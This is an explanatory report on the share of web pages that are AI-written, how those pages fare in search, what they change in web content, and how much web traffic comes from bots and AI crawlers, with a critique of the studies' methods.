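| Personal or organizational sites | 2.3% | 20.3% |
| Ads from Google AdSense | 16.9% | 12.1% |
| Ads from networks for high-quality sites | 3.7% | 6.3% |
| Subscription or donation links | 3.1% | 8.6% |
| Newsletter and similar tools | 2.3% | 7.1% |

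He, Ardi and colleagues conclude that machine-written sites tend to rely on one-off visits. AdSense is easy to join and can earn a site's owner money from a visitor who never returns, while subscriptions and newsletters only work if people come back.

Some owners run many sites. The largest group that the researchers could link through a shared AdSense account has 18 sites about subjects such as recipes and home life. Each covers one narrow keyword, such as eggs, and credits all its articles to a single fictitious author with an AI-generated portrait. Together they have over 290,000 posts.

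Another 32 sites have identical code and no ads. They publish general articles and link to customers of SAPE, a Russian network that sells links to website owners who want their sites to rank higher in search results. These 32 sites can earn money even if no one reads them, as long as search engines detect the links.

### What people find when they search

To see what people might come across, He, Ardi and colleagues entered the titles of 10,000 how-to articles from the advice site wikiHow into Microsoft's search engine Bing between February and August 2025. Of the 18,169 sites in the results that had enough text to classify, 13.6 percent were mostly machine-written.

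At least one machine-written site appeared in the top 10 results for 43.8 percent of the questions, and in the top 20 for 63.5 percent. These sites appeared about six times each on average, which works out to about 15,000 of the roughly 200,000 results, or one or two per question. Bing ranked them only slightly lower than other sites, with a median position of 12 compared with 11.

Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* covers Google results for 31,493 search terms in June 2025. It classified 86 percent of the English articles and listicles on the first two pages of results as human-written and 14 percent as AI-generated. The detector, also used for Graphite's superseded count, wrongly flagged 4.2 percent of older articles as AI-generated. If that error rate also applies to Google's results, the AI share was closer to 10 percent.

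The AI share was also lower near the top of Google's results, at 7 percent for articles in first place. Food and news had very little AI text, while productivity and cryptocurrency had the most. The figures for Bing and Google are close, but one is a share of sites and the other a share of articles, and they come from different types of search.

Chatbots with web search cite sources with slightly more AI text. Graphite found that 18 percent of the articles cited by ChatGPT and Perplexity were AI-generated. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos asked four such chatbots 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, and found that about 16 percent of the sources were AI-generated.

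### Why published volume and search results differ

Graphite compares the 14 percent of articles in Google's results that are AI-generated with the roughly 50 percent of new articles that are, and concludes that AI articles perform badly in search. The comparison exaggerates how badly they perform, because Google also ranks old articles. Suppose 45 percent of the articles in its results are from before ChatGPT, and 40 percent of the newer ones are AI-generated. Even if authorship made no difference to ranking, only 22 percent of the results (40 percent of 55 percent) would be AI-generated.

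The comparison of ranks is better evidence, since it looks only at articles that Google showed. Graphite also paired AI articles with human ones for the same search term. On average the human article ranked higher, by more than chance could explain. But the human articles may have been on older, better-known sites, which tend to rank higher.

*Google Doesn’t Punish AI Content; It Punishes Bad Content (331k Pages Studied)* (Law, 2026) breaks the process into stages. Search Engine Journal notes that the 331,000 pages come from several different samples. All the pages have at least 350 words.

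Google can show a page in its results only after adding it to its index. Ahrefs found that Google had indexed 49 percent of pages with little AI text, compared with 40 percent of those with at least 80 percent AI text. In June 2026, pages with at least 80 percent AI text made up 8.4 percent of first-place results and 11.7 percent of tenth-place results. Ahrefs also found that pages with less than 50 percent AI text had two to three times as many impressions (appearances in Google's results) as the others.

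Differences in indexing and impressions compound. If Google indexes 490 of 1,000 human-written pages and 400 of 1,000 AI-written pages, and each indexed human page gets 2.5 times as many impressions as each indexed AI page, the AI pages receive 400 / (400 + 490 × 2.5), or about 25 percent of impressions, despite being half of the pages published. This example is only a rough guide because it combines rates from different samples.

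Law believes that AI text does worse because it is usually of lower quality, not because Google detects and penalizes it. Google's stated policy allows AI text unless its main purpose is to manipulate rankings. The results fit Law's explanation, since pages don't suddenly vanish from the index or the top positions once they reach a certain share of AI text. The results also fit a simpler possibility that Law mentions, which is that sites with a lot of AI text tend to be newer and less established.

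Law also found no sharp fall in impressions over time, although marketers have described sites that filled up with AI articles, gained traffic and lost it within months. Ahrefs looked only at pages still online, so its data would miss the worst collapses if owners delete their articles after losing traffic.

The number of pages published is also a poor guide to how much people read, because text costs so little to generate that an owner with 290,000 generated posts needs only a few of them to attract visitors. Visokay and colleagues found that AI text is most common on sites with few important incoming links, which also suggests that many AI pages get few readers.

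### Has growth levelled off?

Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* reported, based on Graphite's figures, that the flood of AI writing had levelled off. Visokay and colleagues report that the AI-written share of all pages has been growing faster since January 2025. Both can be true, because Graphite measures what people publish each quarter and Visokay and colleagues measure everything in the crawl.

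Suppose the web has 1,000 articles, all human-written. People add 200 every year, half of them AI-written, and nobody deletes anything.

| Year | New articles | AI share of new articles | All articles | AI share of all articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 1,000 | 0% |
| 1 | 200 | 50% | 1,200 | 8.3% |
| 2 | 200 | 50% | 1,400 | 14.3% |
| 3 | 200 | 50% | 1,600 | 18.8% |
| 4 | 200 | 50% | 1,800 | 22.2% |

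The AI share of new articles stays constant, but the AI share of all articles rises every year because each year's new articles have a higher AI share than the existing ones. The overall share would keep rising towards 50 percent.

But the example doesn't explain why growth sped up. In the table, the share rises by 8.3 points in the first year and only 3.5 in the fourth. On the real web, growth could have stayed steady for longer, because the AI share of new articles was still rising in 2023 and 2024.

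The AI share of all pages grows at a rate that depends on how fast new pages replace old ones and on the gap between the AI shares of new pages and of all pages. From February 2023 to January 2025, Graphite's estimate of the AI share of new articles averaged perhaps 36 percent, and the AI share of all English pages averaged about 9 percent, a gap of 27 points. From then until August 2026, the averages were about 50 and 24 percent, a gap of 26 points. If pages were replaced at a constant rate, growth should have been almost the same in both periods, but Visokay and colleagues estimate that it rose from 6.7 to 10.8 points a year.

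One possible explanation is that AI text levelled off in articles but kept spreading on other kinds of pages, such as product descriptions and small businesses' service pages. Graphite leaves these pages out, while Visokay and colleagues include them if they have enough text. Rewrites of old pages, changes in what the crawler visits or a rise in false positives could also contribute.

It seems less likely that Graphite's detectors have stopped recognizing AI text. In Graphite's tests, all three recognized at least 95 percent of the articles from each recent model. But Graphite tested them only on unedited articles, not on AI drafts that a person had reworked. If such drafts have become more common, the flat line could hide some growth.

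Word counts, which don't depend on a detector, are inconclusive. Bestvater and colleagues counted words that AI models tend to use, such as "delve" and "tapestry", in pages published since ChatGPT's release. These appeared 25.7 times per 10,000 words in the first half of 2024 and 26.0 times in the first half of 2026. Over the same two years, em dashes rose from 5.3 to 11.2. Newer models may use more dashes and fewer of the listed words, so neither count reliably measures the amount of AI text.

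The April study counts many kinds of new pages, but its data end in May 2025, just after Graphite's share flattened, so extending it would help. If the AI share of new sites has kept rising well beyond 35 percent, the plateau is probably limited to articles. If it has stayed at 35 percent, the acceleration that Visokay and colleagues report would be much harder to explain.

If the AI-written share of all English pages keeps rising by 10.8 points a year from its August 2026 level of 32.8 percent, it will pass 50 percent in early 2028. If Graphite's figure for new articles is still around 50 percent then, the plateau could no longer apply to English pages in general, unless human-written pages were disappearing faster than AI-written ones or owners were using models to rewrite existing pages.

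## How AI-written text changes what the web says

Dolezal and colleagues also examined whether the spread of AI text is changing what webpages contain. They collected six common beliefs about its effects from online discussions, surveyed Americans about them, and tested each one on the pages they had sampled from the Wayback Machine. The evidence supported two of the six.

For each belief, Dolezal and colleagues chose one measure, calculated it for each month's pages, and checked whether it correlated with the monthly score for AI-generated and AI-assisted text. A correlation of 1 means the two series rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 means they have no linear relationship, and −1 means one falls in exact proportion as the other rises. The researchers treated a correlation as significant if chance alone would produce one that strong less than one time in 20 (a p-value below 0.05).

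| Belief about AI text | What the researchers measured | Correlation with AI score | p-value | US adults who agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The range of ideas is shrinking | Similarity in meaning between pages | 0.47 | 0.004 | 60.9% |
| False information is more common | Share of claims that fact-checkers refuted | −0.19 | 0.27 | 75.1% |
| Writing is artificially cheerful | Share of pages with a positive tone | 0.56 | 0.0003 | 72.0% |
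| Articles link to fewer sources | Links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | 0.48 | 69.9% |
| Pages are longer but say less | How much the text can be compressed | −0.02 | 0.89 | 60.7% |
| Individual styles are disappearing | Overlap in three-character sequences | 0.24 | 0.17 | 83.0% |

### Pages more alike in meaning

A program can't count ideas directly, so the researchers used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, as Thai and colleagues did when they built EditLens. Here each list has 384 numbers. The usual way to compare two lists, a and b, is cosine similarity:

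similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a₃₈₄b₃₈₄) / (length of a × length of b)

The similarity score is close to 1 for texts with nearly the same meaning and close to 0 for unrelated ones. For example, the vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) both have length 1, so their similarity is (0.6 × 0.8) + (0.8 × 0.6) = 0.96.

The researchers averaged the similarity of up to 10,000 random pairs of pages per month. The average was 33 percent higher among AI-written pages (0.0701) than among the rest (0.0526). Both values are close to zero because two random webpages usually have little in common. If 35 percent of pages are AI-written, and pairs of one AI page and one human page fall halfway between the two averages, the average for the whole web is about 0.059, roughly 12 percent higher than it would be without AI text.

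Embeddings also tend to reflect a text's subject more than the opinion it expresses. Articles for and against a new airport can have very similar embeddings, so the result is weak evidence that the web contains fewer viewpoints. Dolezal and colleagues go beyond this evidence when they suggest that the range of acceptable opinion online may be narrowing.

Some of the 33 percent difference in similarity probably reflects which kinds of sites use AI. He, Ardi and colleagues found that mostly machine-written sites are more often commercial than other sites, and two plumbers' service pages resemble each other even if both plumbers wrote them without AI. The detector may also account for some of the difference, because it selects pages with typical AI wording, and similar wording can make embeddings more similar.

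Text length can also distort measures of how similar texts are. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to different lengths. With one embedding model, the average similarity rose from 0.904 for the first 10 words to 0.968 for the first 150. That increase was eight times the effect Liu had reported in an earlier study, where conservative users' comments seemed to become more alike after ChatGPT's release. When Liu and Shu compared only comments of similar length, they found no such change among conservatives or liberals.

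Liu and Shu found the same problem on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Answers on two technical sites seemed to become more alike after ChatGPT's release. To test this, they replaced every answer with a random one of about the same length, which removed any real change in content. The apparent effect was at least as large as with the real answers, because answers had become longer.

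Length may affect the April study less, since its embedding model was trained to compare sentences. Liu and Shu tested two other models of this kind and found that length hardly affected one but strongly affected the other. Length could still explain part of the difference, because Visokay and colleagues found that the share of AI text varies with page length, and Dolezal and colleagues don't mention adjusting for length.

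Experiments in which researchers randomly assign who gets help from AI provide better evidence. Liu and Shu reanalysed 293 short stories from an experiment by Doshi and Hauser. Stories by writers who had seen one AI-generated idea were more alike than stories by writers who had seen none, with all three embedding models that Liu and Shu tried. AI editing seems to have a similar effect. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), language models changed the meaning of essays much more than people did when revising their own, and in less varied directions.

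News may be an exception. *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025) reports that AI-generated articles were on average less similar to human-written articles on the same topic, although their similarity scores varied less. AI rewrites of the news can therefore add some variety to the coverage of a topic, even if the rewrites fall within a narrow range.

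### A more positive tone

Dolezal and colleagues measured tone with a program, trained on 124 million tweets, that labels a text as negative, neutral or positive. The share of positive pages rose with the AI score. The average positive score was 107 percent higher for AI-written pages (0.70) than for the others (0.34).

The program read only the first 500 characters of each text, about 80 words. Many company pages open with a welcome or a sales pitch, and a line like "We're proud to serve our customers" is positive whether the owner or a chatbot wrote it. Since AI-written sites are more often commercial, the 107 percent figure reflects what the pages are for as well as who wrote them.

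*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) compares texts with the same purpose. After an online petition platform added an AI writing tool, its English-language petitions became less neutral and modestly more positive.

Other studies don't consistently find AI text more positive. *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025), a review of earlier research, concludes that AI text is more neutral than human text and that results on positive and negative tone conflict. Compared with human writing, AI-generated news articles contained less fear and anger in one of the studies it covers, while AI-generated hotel reviews were more emotional in another.

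Tone also depends on what people want the text to achieve. In *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026) examined 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews of businesses from 2023 and 2024, focusing on the week after OpenAI released a new model or cut its prices. Unverified reviews included more one-star ratings and fewer five-star ones than reviews Trustpilot had linked to a confirmed transaction or experience, mainly after new models came out. The researchers think some firms use AI to attack competitors, though they note that Trustpilot may simply be better at removing fake praise. They did not identify which reviews AI had written.

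### When both series rise over time

The correlations for similarity and tone are based on 33 monthly values, and the AI share rose during most of that period. Anything else that rose steadily between 2022 and 2025 would also correlate with the AI share. If the Internet Archive had gradually stored more company pages, for instance, the monthly samples could have become more alike and more cheerful even if AI had no effect.

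The p-values also assume that the months are independent. In a series that changes slowly, one month's value largely predicts the next, so 33 months provide less evidence than 33 unrelated observations. Liu and Shu's own test makes some allowance for this dependence. When they ran it on simulated monthly data in which nothing had changed, it still gave a significant result in 10 to 15 percent of runs instead of the expected 5 percent.

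A better test would be whether pages became more alike in the months when the AI share rose fastest. Dolezal and colleagues don't report such a test, and The Decoder points out that their correlations don't establish causes. The direct comparison between AI-written and other pages is less affected by trends over time, but it still mixes different kinds of pages.

With only 33 months of data, a correlation weaker than about 0.34 can't be statistically significant. A study of this size would miss a true correlation of 0.3 about 60 percent of the time. Even if the months were independent, the correlation of 0.24 for writing style would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.5. That range includes the 0.47 the researchers found for meaning, so they may have missed a real loss of individual style.

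### The search for false statements

The fact-check is the weakest of the six tests. The researchers had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, extract up to five checkable claims from each page, such as dates and statistics. They paid 50 people to look for evidence online and rate each claim as supported, refuted, lacking enough evidence or having conflicting evidence. Only refuted claims counted as errors.

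Each person checked five pages, or roughly 250 in total by The Decoder's count, which is seven or eight a month. That is at most 38 claims a month. If 5 percent of claims on human-written pages were false and the rate were twice as high on AI-written pages, the overall error rate would rise from 5 to 6.75 percent once AI wrote 35 percent of pages. The fact-checkers would then find between two and three false claims a month instead of about two, a difference small enough that chance could easily hide it.

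The checkers also spent little time on each claim. They took 41 minutes on average for up to 25 claims, or about 100 seconds each if they had all 25. The researchers had some claims checked twice to measure how often people agreed, but they don't report the result.

Many invented details can't be refuted. If a chatbot makes up a satisfied customer for a roofing company, a fact-checker will probably find nothing about that person and mark the claim "not enough evidence". Dolezal told 404 Media, as quoted by The Decoder, that AI could still be increasing the number of claims that nobody can verify.

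Some evidence of this comes from Wikipedia, where editors are supposed to cite a source for their claims. Wiki Education, which trains new editors, ran 3,078 articles from its programmes through Pangram, which flagged 178 as AI-written. Wiki Education's staff spent a month of summer 2025 checking the flagged articles. They expected invented sources but found them in only 7 percent of the articles, according to the organization's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, published in January 2026. More often, the source was real but did not contain the claim. More than two-thirds of the articles had this problem, and in most of the flagged articles it affected nearly every sentence with a citation.

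A claim that is missing from its source may still be true, so these articles don't show how often AI text is false. Wiki Education did not check a matching set of human-written articles, and new editors make citation errors without AI too. The organization still uses Pangram to decide which texts need checking. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (July 2026) reports that flagged text is still likely to fail verification. In March 2026, the English Wikipedia banned editors from adding text generated by chatbots.

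The April study provides little reassurance about accuracy. Dolezal and colleagues correctly state that they found no significant evidence of more errors, but their data can't establish their later claim that accuracy "may not be a concern in online discourse at present".

### Links, padding and style

The measures for the other three unsupported beliefs were also poor matches for what people worry about.

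The researchers counted links per 1,000 words after removing menus, headers, footers and sidebars. They call these outbound links, but the method they describe doesn't separate links to other sites from links within the same site. It also counts advertising links and the paid links that some AI-written sites carry, so a page can have many links without citing any sources for its claims.

To measure padding, the researchers used gzip, a program that shrinks files by replacing repeated strings of characters with short references. If a 10,000-byte text shrinks to 4,000 bytes, its compression ratio is either 10,000 / 4,000 = 2.5 or 4,000 / 10,000 = 0.4, depending on the definition. The paper uses the first definition in its results and the second in its methods, but this hardly matters because a correlation of −0.02 is negligible in either direction. A bigger problem is that gzip detects repeated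 characters, so it can miss repetition when a chatbot makes the same point three times in different words. The researchers also didn't test whether pages had become longer, although this was part of the belief. On one site that He, Ardi and colleagues examined, the median post fell from 474 to 373 words and posts became more formulaic after an apparent switch to AI.

The results section refers to "writing style embeddings", but the methods section describes a simpler measure of style. The researchers split the first 2,000 characters of each text into overlapping sequences of three characters, so "the web" gives "the", "he ", "e w", " we" and "web". They then divided the number of distinct sequences that two texts share by the number that appear in at least one of them. If two texts each have 600 distinct sequences and share 300, their similarity is 300 / 900, or 0.33.

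This measure depends heavily on vocabulary and subject. It also counts each sequence only once per text, so a page with one dash and a page with ten can get the same score. Features that people associate with chatbots, such as sentence rhythm and paragraph endings, barely affect it.

*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a human-computer interaction conference, cites an analysis of 880,000 texts with nearly the opposite result. In that analysis, language models left the core content unchanged but made the writing simpler and more uniform. The texts came from many fields and were not a sample of webpages, so both results can be right.

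### Dashes, Oxford commas and "not just X, it's Y"

Pew's counts of particular words and punctuation marks provide more direct evidence that the web's wording is changing. In pages published after ChatGPT's release, Bestvater and colleagues counted four features that tend to be common in AI-written text. These included the Oxford comma, which comes before the "and" in a list of three or more items, and a group of 27 words and phrases such as "delve", "pivotal" and "testament".

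| Uses per 10,000 words | First half of 2023 | Second half of 2023 | Second half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Em dashes | 5.8 | 4.2 | 8.6 | 11.2 |
| Oxford commas | 34.0 | 42.6 | 51.1 | 55.5 |
| Typical AI vocabulary | 11.9 | 21.4 | 28.2 | 26.0 |
| "Not just X, it's Y" | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 2.4 |

Since the first half of 2023, em dashes have almost doubled, Oxford commas have increased by 63 percent, vocabulary typical of AI has more than doubled, and "not just X, it's Y" has nearly tripled. These increases depend heavily on the starting point. Since the second half of 2023, AI vocabulary has risen by only 21 percent and "not just X, it's Y" by 26 percent, while em dashes have increased by 166 percent. The figures for the first half of 2023 are based on pages that were at most a few months old, and most pages have no date, so the samples can't have included many of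 them.

The two features with the smallest increases became slightly less common after late 2025. This could be because newer models use them less or people have learned to edit them out. The word list includes ordinary words such as "key", "significant" and "essential", whose frequency changes with the kinds of pages in the sample.

These counts show that some features of AI writing are becoming more common on recent webpages with a date. The April study's measure of style would probably miss most of this change. The counts can't show that individual styles are disappearing, because people may also be picking up habits from the AI text they read.

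### What Americans believe

The survey behind the last column of the first table had 853 participants, recruited through the online platform Prolific to match US adults in age, sex and ethnicity. About 300 of them rated each statement on a seven-point scale, so the margin of error is four to six percentage points. For the statement about false information, the paper reports that 75.1 percent agreed, 14.3 percent were neutral and 20.6 percent disagreed, which adds up to 110 percent. If the mistake is in the first figure, it should be 65.1 percent.

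People's beliefs differ most from the measurements on style. People were most likely to agree that individual styles are disappearing, which the researchers couldn't confirm, while only about 61 percent thought the range of ideas was shrinking, which the measurements supported. People may still be right about style, because the measure was crude. The statement about false information was also about whether people *encounter* more of it, which they could even if the average webpage is as accurate as before, because they find pages through searches and social media rather than at random.

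The survey's wording may also have raised agreement. Every statement described a change for the worse, and some people tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content. Giving half of the participants statements that described improvements would have shown how large this effect was.

With neutral answers excluded, people who rarely used AI agreed with the statements 88.3 percent of the time, compared with 76.2 percent for regular users. The gap was larger between people with an unfavourable view of AI's effect on society (91.3 percent) and everyone else (71.1 percent). Dolezal and colleagues worry that such people may start to distrust everything they read online, even what is true, but the study did not test this.

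### Who might benefit

Dolezal and colleagues also list possible benefits. AI can help people who struggle with reading and writing, or who use a second language, take part in online discussions. It can also summarize complicated documents and translate information into languages with little text online. The researchers cite other work on these uses but did not measure them.

Some signs suggest that people do use AI to write for readers in other countries. He, Ardi and colleagues report that the mostly machine-written sites in their study, all in English, include many for businesses that serve markets such as Pakistan, the Philippines and the United Arab Emirates. Some of these businesses might otherwise have paid a writer or had no English site. But such sites can also belong to marketing firms abroad, and a count of sites doesn't show whether customers find them useful.

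Software that helps people write in English as a second language may also remove some of their individual style. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) trained programs to identify scientists' native languages from their English papers. A combined measure of the programs' accuracy was 10 to 12 percentage points lower for papers from after chatbots arrived than for papers from before neural machine translation, which spread around 2016. Most of the drop came before chatbots, and the later part was not statistically significant. Translation software may have started the trend, and chatbots seem to have continued it. The fading of these traces might help scientists who worry that reviewers will judge their English, but it also makes their writing more uniform.

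Wiki Education found AI more useful for research than for writing. It asked students in seven classes to fill in a survey whenever they used AI for their Wikipedia assignments, and 87 percent of the 102 responses described AI as helpful. Students used it to find sources, spot gaps in articles and correct grammar, and none reported using it to draft text. The students chose when to respond, so the figure probably overstates how often AI helped.

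Translation has had more mixed results. The English Wikipedia allows AI-assisted translation despite its ban on chatbot text, but 404 Media's *AI translations are adding hallucinations to Wikipedia articles* describes errors in articles by translators from a group called OKA. Wikipedia's editors decided against a general ban on the group's translations, but they will block any OKA translator who receives four warnings within six months for adding content that fails verification and then adds more such content.

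## How much of the web's traffic comes from AI

Gizmodo's subheading also described new pages as "increasingly AI-consumed". Several companies that run or protect large numbers of websites have recently estimated the share of requests that come from bots, or automated programs, with figures ranging from about 30 to almost 60 percent. The share they can trace to AI is much smaller, and none of them measures how many new pages AI systems read.

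### What "consumed" could mean

To load a page, a browser or bot sends a server a short message, called a request, asking for a file. Cloudflare (2025), in its annual review of internet traffic, distinguishes three reasons AI companies send bots to request pages. Training crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, copy pages in bulk for developers to train models on. Search crawlers, such as OAI-SearchBot, build an index that a chatbot can search later. "User action" bots, such as ChatGPT-User, fetch a page because someone has just asked a question. AI agents can also fill in a form on the page or buy something.

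Request counts don't show how AI systems used the pages they fetched. A developer may remove a crawled page from the training data, and a chatbot may fetch ten pages and use two. The counts can also understate use, since a chatbot can draw on one stored copy of a page for thousands of answers.

### Bots that aren't AI

Many bots have little to do with AI, including search crawlers, monitoring services, and the scrapers that shops use to copy competitors' prices.

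Weiss (2026), in *The Great Divergence*, breaks down the traffic from verified bots, whose identity Cloudflare has confirmed, for the first quarter of 2026:

| Type of verified bot | What it does | Share of verified bot traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine crawler | Indexes pages for search results | 31.1% |
| AI crawler | Collects pages, mostly for training | 21.8% |
| SEO and analytics | Checks how sites rank in search engines | 13.3% |
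| Advertising and marketing | Checks pages that carry ads | 10.6% |
| Page preview | Makes the preview of a link in a chat | 6.6% |
| Monitoring | Checks whether a site is working | 3.7% |
| AI search | Indexes pages for AI search products | 3.2% |

The two AI categories add up to 25 percent. The report carries the Cloudflare Radar name but appeared on a separate site, so its figures warrant some caution, though they are in line with Cloudflare's own for 2025. Search and AI traffic are also hard to separate, because Google uses the pages collected by its main crawler, Googlebot, both for its search index and for training AI. Googlebot made over 28 percent of verified bot requests in 2025.

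The table covers only bots that identify themselves, and many scrapers don't. According to HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026), scraping attempts made up about 18 percent of traffic at the company's typical customer in 2025, up from 10 percent in 2022. Some of these scrapers may be collecting data for AI, but site owners usually can't tell.

### What Cloudflare's 57.5 percent counts

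On 3 June 2026, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced that bots had passed human traffic online "for the first time in the Internet's history". He had first expected this to happen at the end of 2027, then revised that to early 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Bots have now passed human traffic online* (2026) gives the split as 57.5 percent bots and 42.5 percent humans.

The numbers come from Radar, Cloudflare's public statistics service. Cloudflare's *Bot vs. Human*, the page with the live chart, defines bot traffic as any non-human traffic. The chart covers only sites that use Cloudflare's network, about a fifth of the web. PPC Land's *Bots now outnumber humans on the web* (2026) reports that the percentage refers to requests for HTML content, a detail many headlines left out. An HTML file contains a page's text and structure. A browser then requests the images, fonts and scripts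 separately, while a crawler often takes only the HTML.

Bots' share of traffic depends heavily on which files are counted. Weiss reports that in early 2026 bots made over half of HTML requests but only 30.5 percent of all web requests. Suppose bots open 55 pages and people open 45, so bots make 55 percent of the HTML requests. If people's browsers also load two other files with each page and the bots load none, people make 135 requests and the bots' share drops to 29 percent. Real pages usually have many more files, but browsers keep copies of some, and some bots load them too.

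According to *Cloudflare*, an article on the Hungarian technology site HWSW, the security specialist Davi Ottenheimer criticized Cloudflare, arguing that the company had singled out a subset of its data and that its public figures for total traffic still showed a human majority.

The two measures are easy to mix up. Bots made up 30 percent of web traffic across all types of content in FlowingData's *Bots account for almost a third of web traffic* (2025), and their share was almost the same in early 2026. FlowingData's *Bot traffic surpasses human traffic* (2026) compares that 30 percent with a figure from the other measure nine months later, and asks whether the figure will be 90 percent next year.

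The HTML figure also changes from day to day. Thubron (2026), in *Bots have officially overtaken humans on the internet*, reports about 56 percent, with a high of 62 percent in the previous week. In Gibraltar, it was above 90 percent. Thubron attributes such extremes to data centres and services that disguise a user's location.

### Bots were ahead before June 2026

Cloudflare's own review of 2025 contradicts the claim that bots took the lead for the first time in June 2026. The review classified HTML requests by who made them, and PPC Land's *AI crawlers now consume 4.2% of web traffic as internet grows 19%* gives the averages for the year:

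| Source of HTML requests | 2025 average | 2 December 2025 | Early June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 43.5% | 47% | 42.5% |
| Bots other than AI bots and Googlebot | 47.9% | 44% | – |
| Googlebot | 4.5% | 5% | – |
| AI bots | 4.2% | about 4% | – |
| All bots | 56.5% | 53% | 57.5% |

The bot share in June 2026 was only about one percentage point above the 2025 average. In January 2025, the share from non-AI bots alone was already seven points higher than the share from people, and the gap reached 25 points in early June before narrowing somewhat in the autumn. If Cloudflare classified requests the same way throughout, the bot share in 2026 returned to a level it had reached before.

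Cloudflare may have changed its method, which could explain part of the confusion. Thubron writes that the company began sorting traffic by newer types of bot in 2025, so its charts don't go back very far. Prince also admitted the data were messy, according to InfoCom's *Η Cloudflare βλέπει τα bots να περνούν μπροστά από τους ανθρώπους online* (2026).

Other sources had reported long before that bots made up most web traffic. MPR News' *In a battle for web traffic, bad bots are going after grandma* (2014) cites a study that put their share at more than 60 percent, eight years before ChatGPT. In IBM's *The web's top user?*, the company's Rynne Whitnah says that bots have in a sense outnumbered humans for quite a long time, and calls the June figure a shift but not a seismic one.

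### Why Thales has a different number and date

Thales' *Bad Bot Report* (2026) puts bots at 53 percent of internet traffic in 2025. Thales is a French technology group that owns the security firm Imperva, which has published these reports for over a decade. Osmonbekov says that Thales dates the year bots first made up most traffic to 2023, but this appears to be a year too early. According to the web-hosting company Kinsta, Imperva's 2024 report put bots at 49.6 percent, and the next report, based on 2024 traffic, put them at 51 percent. Fortune (2025) also gives 2024 as the first year with a bot majority in Imperva's data.

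Thales and Cloudflare differ less than their crossover dates suggest. For 2025, Thales reports 53 percent and Cloudflare's HTML data average 56.5 percent. Cloudflare's crossover seems to come two years later mainly because that is when Prince announced it.

The companies also observe different websites. Businesses come to Thales for protection from attacks, and "bad bots" make up 40 percent of the traffic it sees, out of 53 percent for all bots, or about three-quarters of bot traffic. IET's *AI bots account for more than half of all web traffic* (2026) misstates this as 40 percent of bot traffic, which would be only 21 percent of all traffic. Thales also monitors interfaces that programs use to exchange data, which people rarely open directly. Akamai put bots at 42 percent of traffic in 2024, when Imperva put them at 51 percent. Because these shares are so close to half, a different mix of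 customers can shift the date when bots overtake people by several years.

### The part that comes from AI

In Cloudflare's 2025 data, AI bots made 4.2 percent of HTML requests on average, ranging from 2.4 percent in April to 6.4 percent in June. Counting Googlebot as an AI bot raises the average to 8.7 percent. Known AI bots therefore made between 7 and 15 percent of bot requests for HTML, depending on whether Googlebot is counted.

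These are probably minimum figures, because the large "non-AI" group contains every bot that Cloudflare detected but didn't identify as an AI bot. That would include a scraper that secretly collects training data.

Cloudflare doesn't appear to have published the same breakdown for June 2026. Even if known AI bots' share of HTML requests had tripled since 2025, it would have been only about 13 percent. Shrivastava (2026), in *AI bots are reshaping the internet as human traffic loses dominance*, reports that AI requests on the network of Fastly, a competitor of Cloudflare, rose by only about 30 percent between January and May 2026. The same growth would have raised the 4 percent in Cloudflare's December data to about 5 percent.

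PPC Land's *US sends 53.5% of global bot traffic, Decodo analysis finds* (2026) says that bots made 57.4 percent of HTML requests in early June and that training crawlers accounted for 50.6 percent "of the total". That total is almost certainly all crawler requests, not all HTML requests. Weiss and colleagues report that training made up 52 percent of crawler requests in June 2026, up from 22 percent in spring 2025, and if training crawlers had made 50.6 percent of all HTML requests, hardly any would be left for other bots.

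Prince blamed the crossover on fast-growing "agentic traffic", but agents in the strict sense can't have caused it, because Weiss puts them at 0.16 percent of verified bot traffic in early 2026. Prince may have meant something broader. According to The Decoder's *Cloudflare CEO says the web's future is "pay to crawl"*, he has said that "bot", "crawler" and "agent" all mean the same thing.

In August 2026, PPC Land was still quoting the June percentage, and no newer share appears to have been widely reported by early December. TechSpot's *Cloudflare says humans could become a "rounding error"* (2026) covers a forecast by Cloudflare's finance chief, Thomas Seifert, that bots will generate 1,000 times as much traffic as people. In June, bots made about 1.35 times as many HTML requests as people. On HUMAN Security's network, automated traffic grew by 23.5 percent in 2025 and human traffic by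 3.1 percent. At those rates, it would take more than 35 years to reach Seifert's ratio, so his forecast assumes much faster growth.

### What grew by 7,851 percent

HUMAN Security gives the most detailed account of AI traffic, based on more than a quadrillion interactions on its customers' sites in 2025. Monthly AI traffic nearly tripled between January and December, growing by 187 percent, although it was even higher in October.

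The company divides this traffic into three groups. Over the whole year, training crawlers accounted for 67.5 percent and "AI scrapers", which collect current information for chatbots and other AI products, for 31.9 percent. Agents account for the remaining 0.6 percent. The proportions changed during the year:

| | January 2025 | December 2025 | Growth reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training crawlers | about 90% | 74% | 136% since January |
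| AI scrapers | about 10% | 24% | 597% since January |
| Agents | close to 0% | 1.7% | 7,851% year over year |

Growth of 7,851 percent means that agent traffic became about 80 times as large. If agents had made 6 out of 10,000 AI requests before that growth, they would make 477 after it. If all AI requests meanwhile rose from 10,000 to 28,700, agents would account for 1.7 percent of them. Their share of all traffic would be smaller. If AI bots make 4 percent of HTML requests, as they did on Cloudflare's network in December 2025, and agents make 1.7 percent of those, then agents make about 7 in 10,000 HTML requests.

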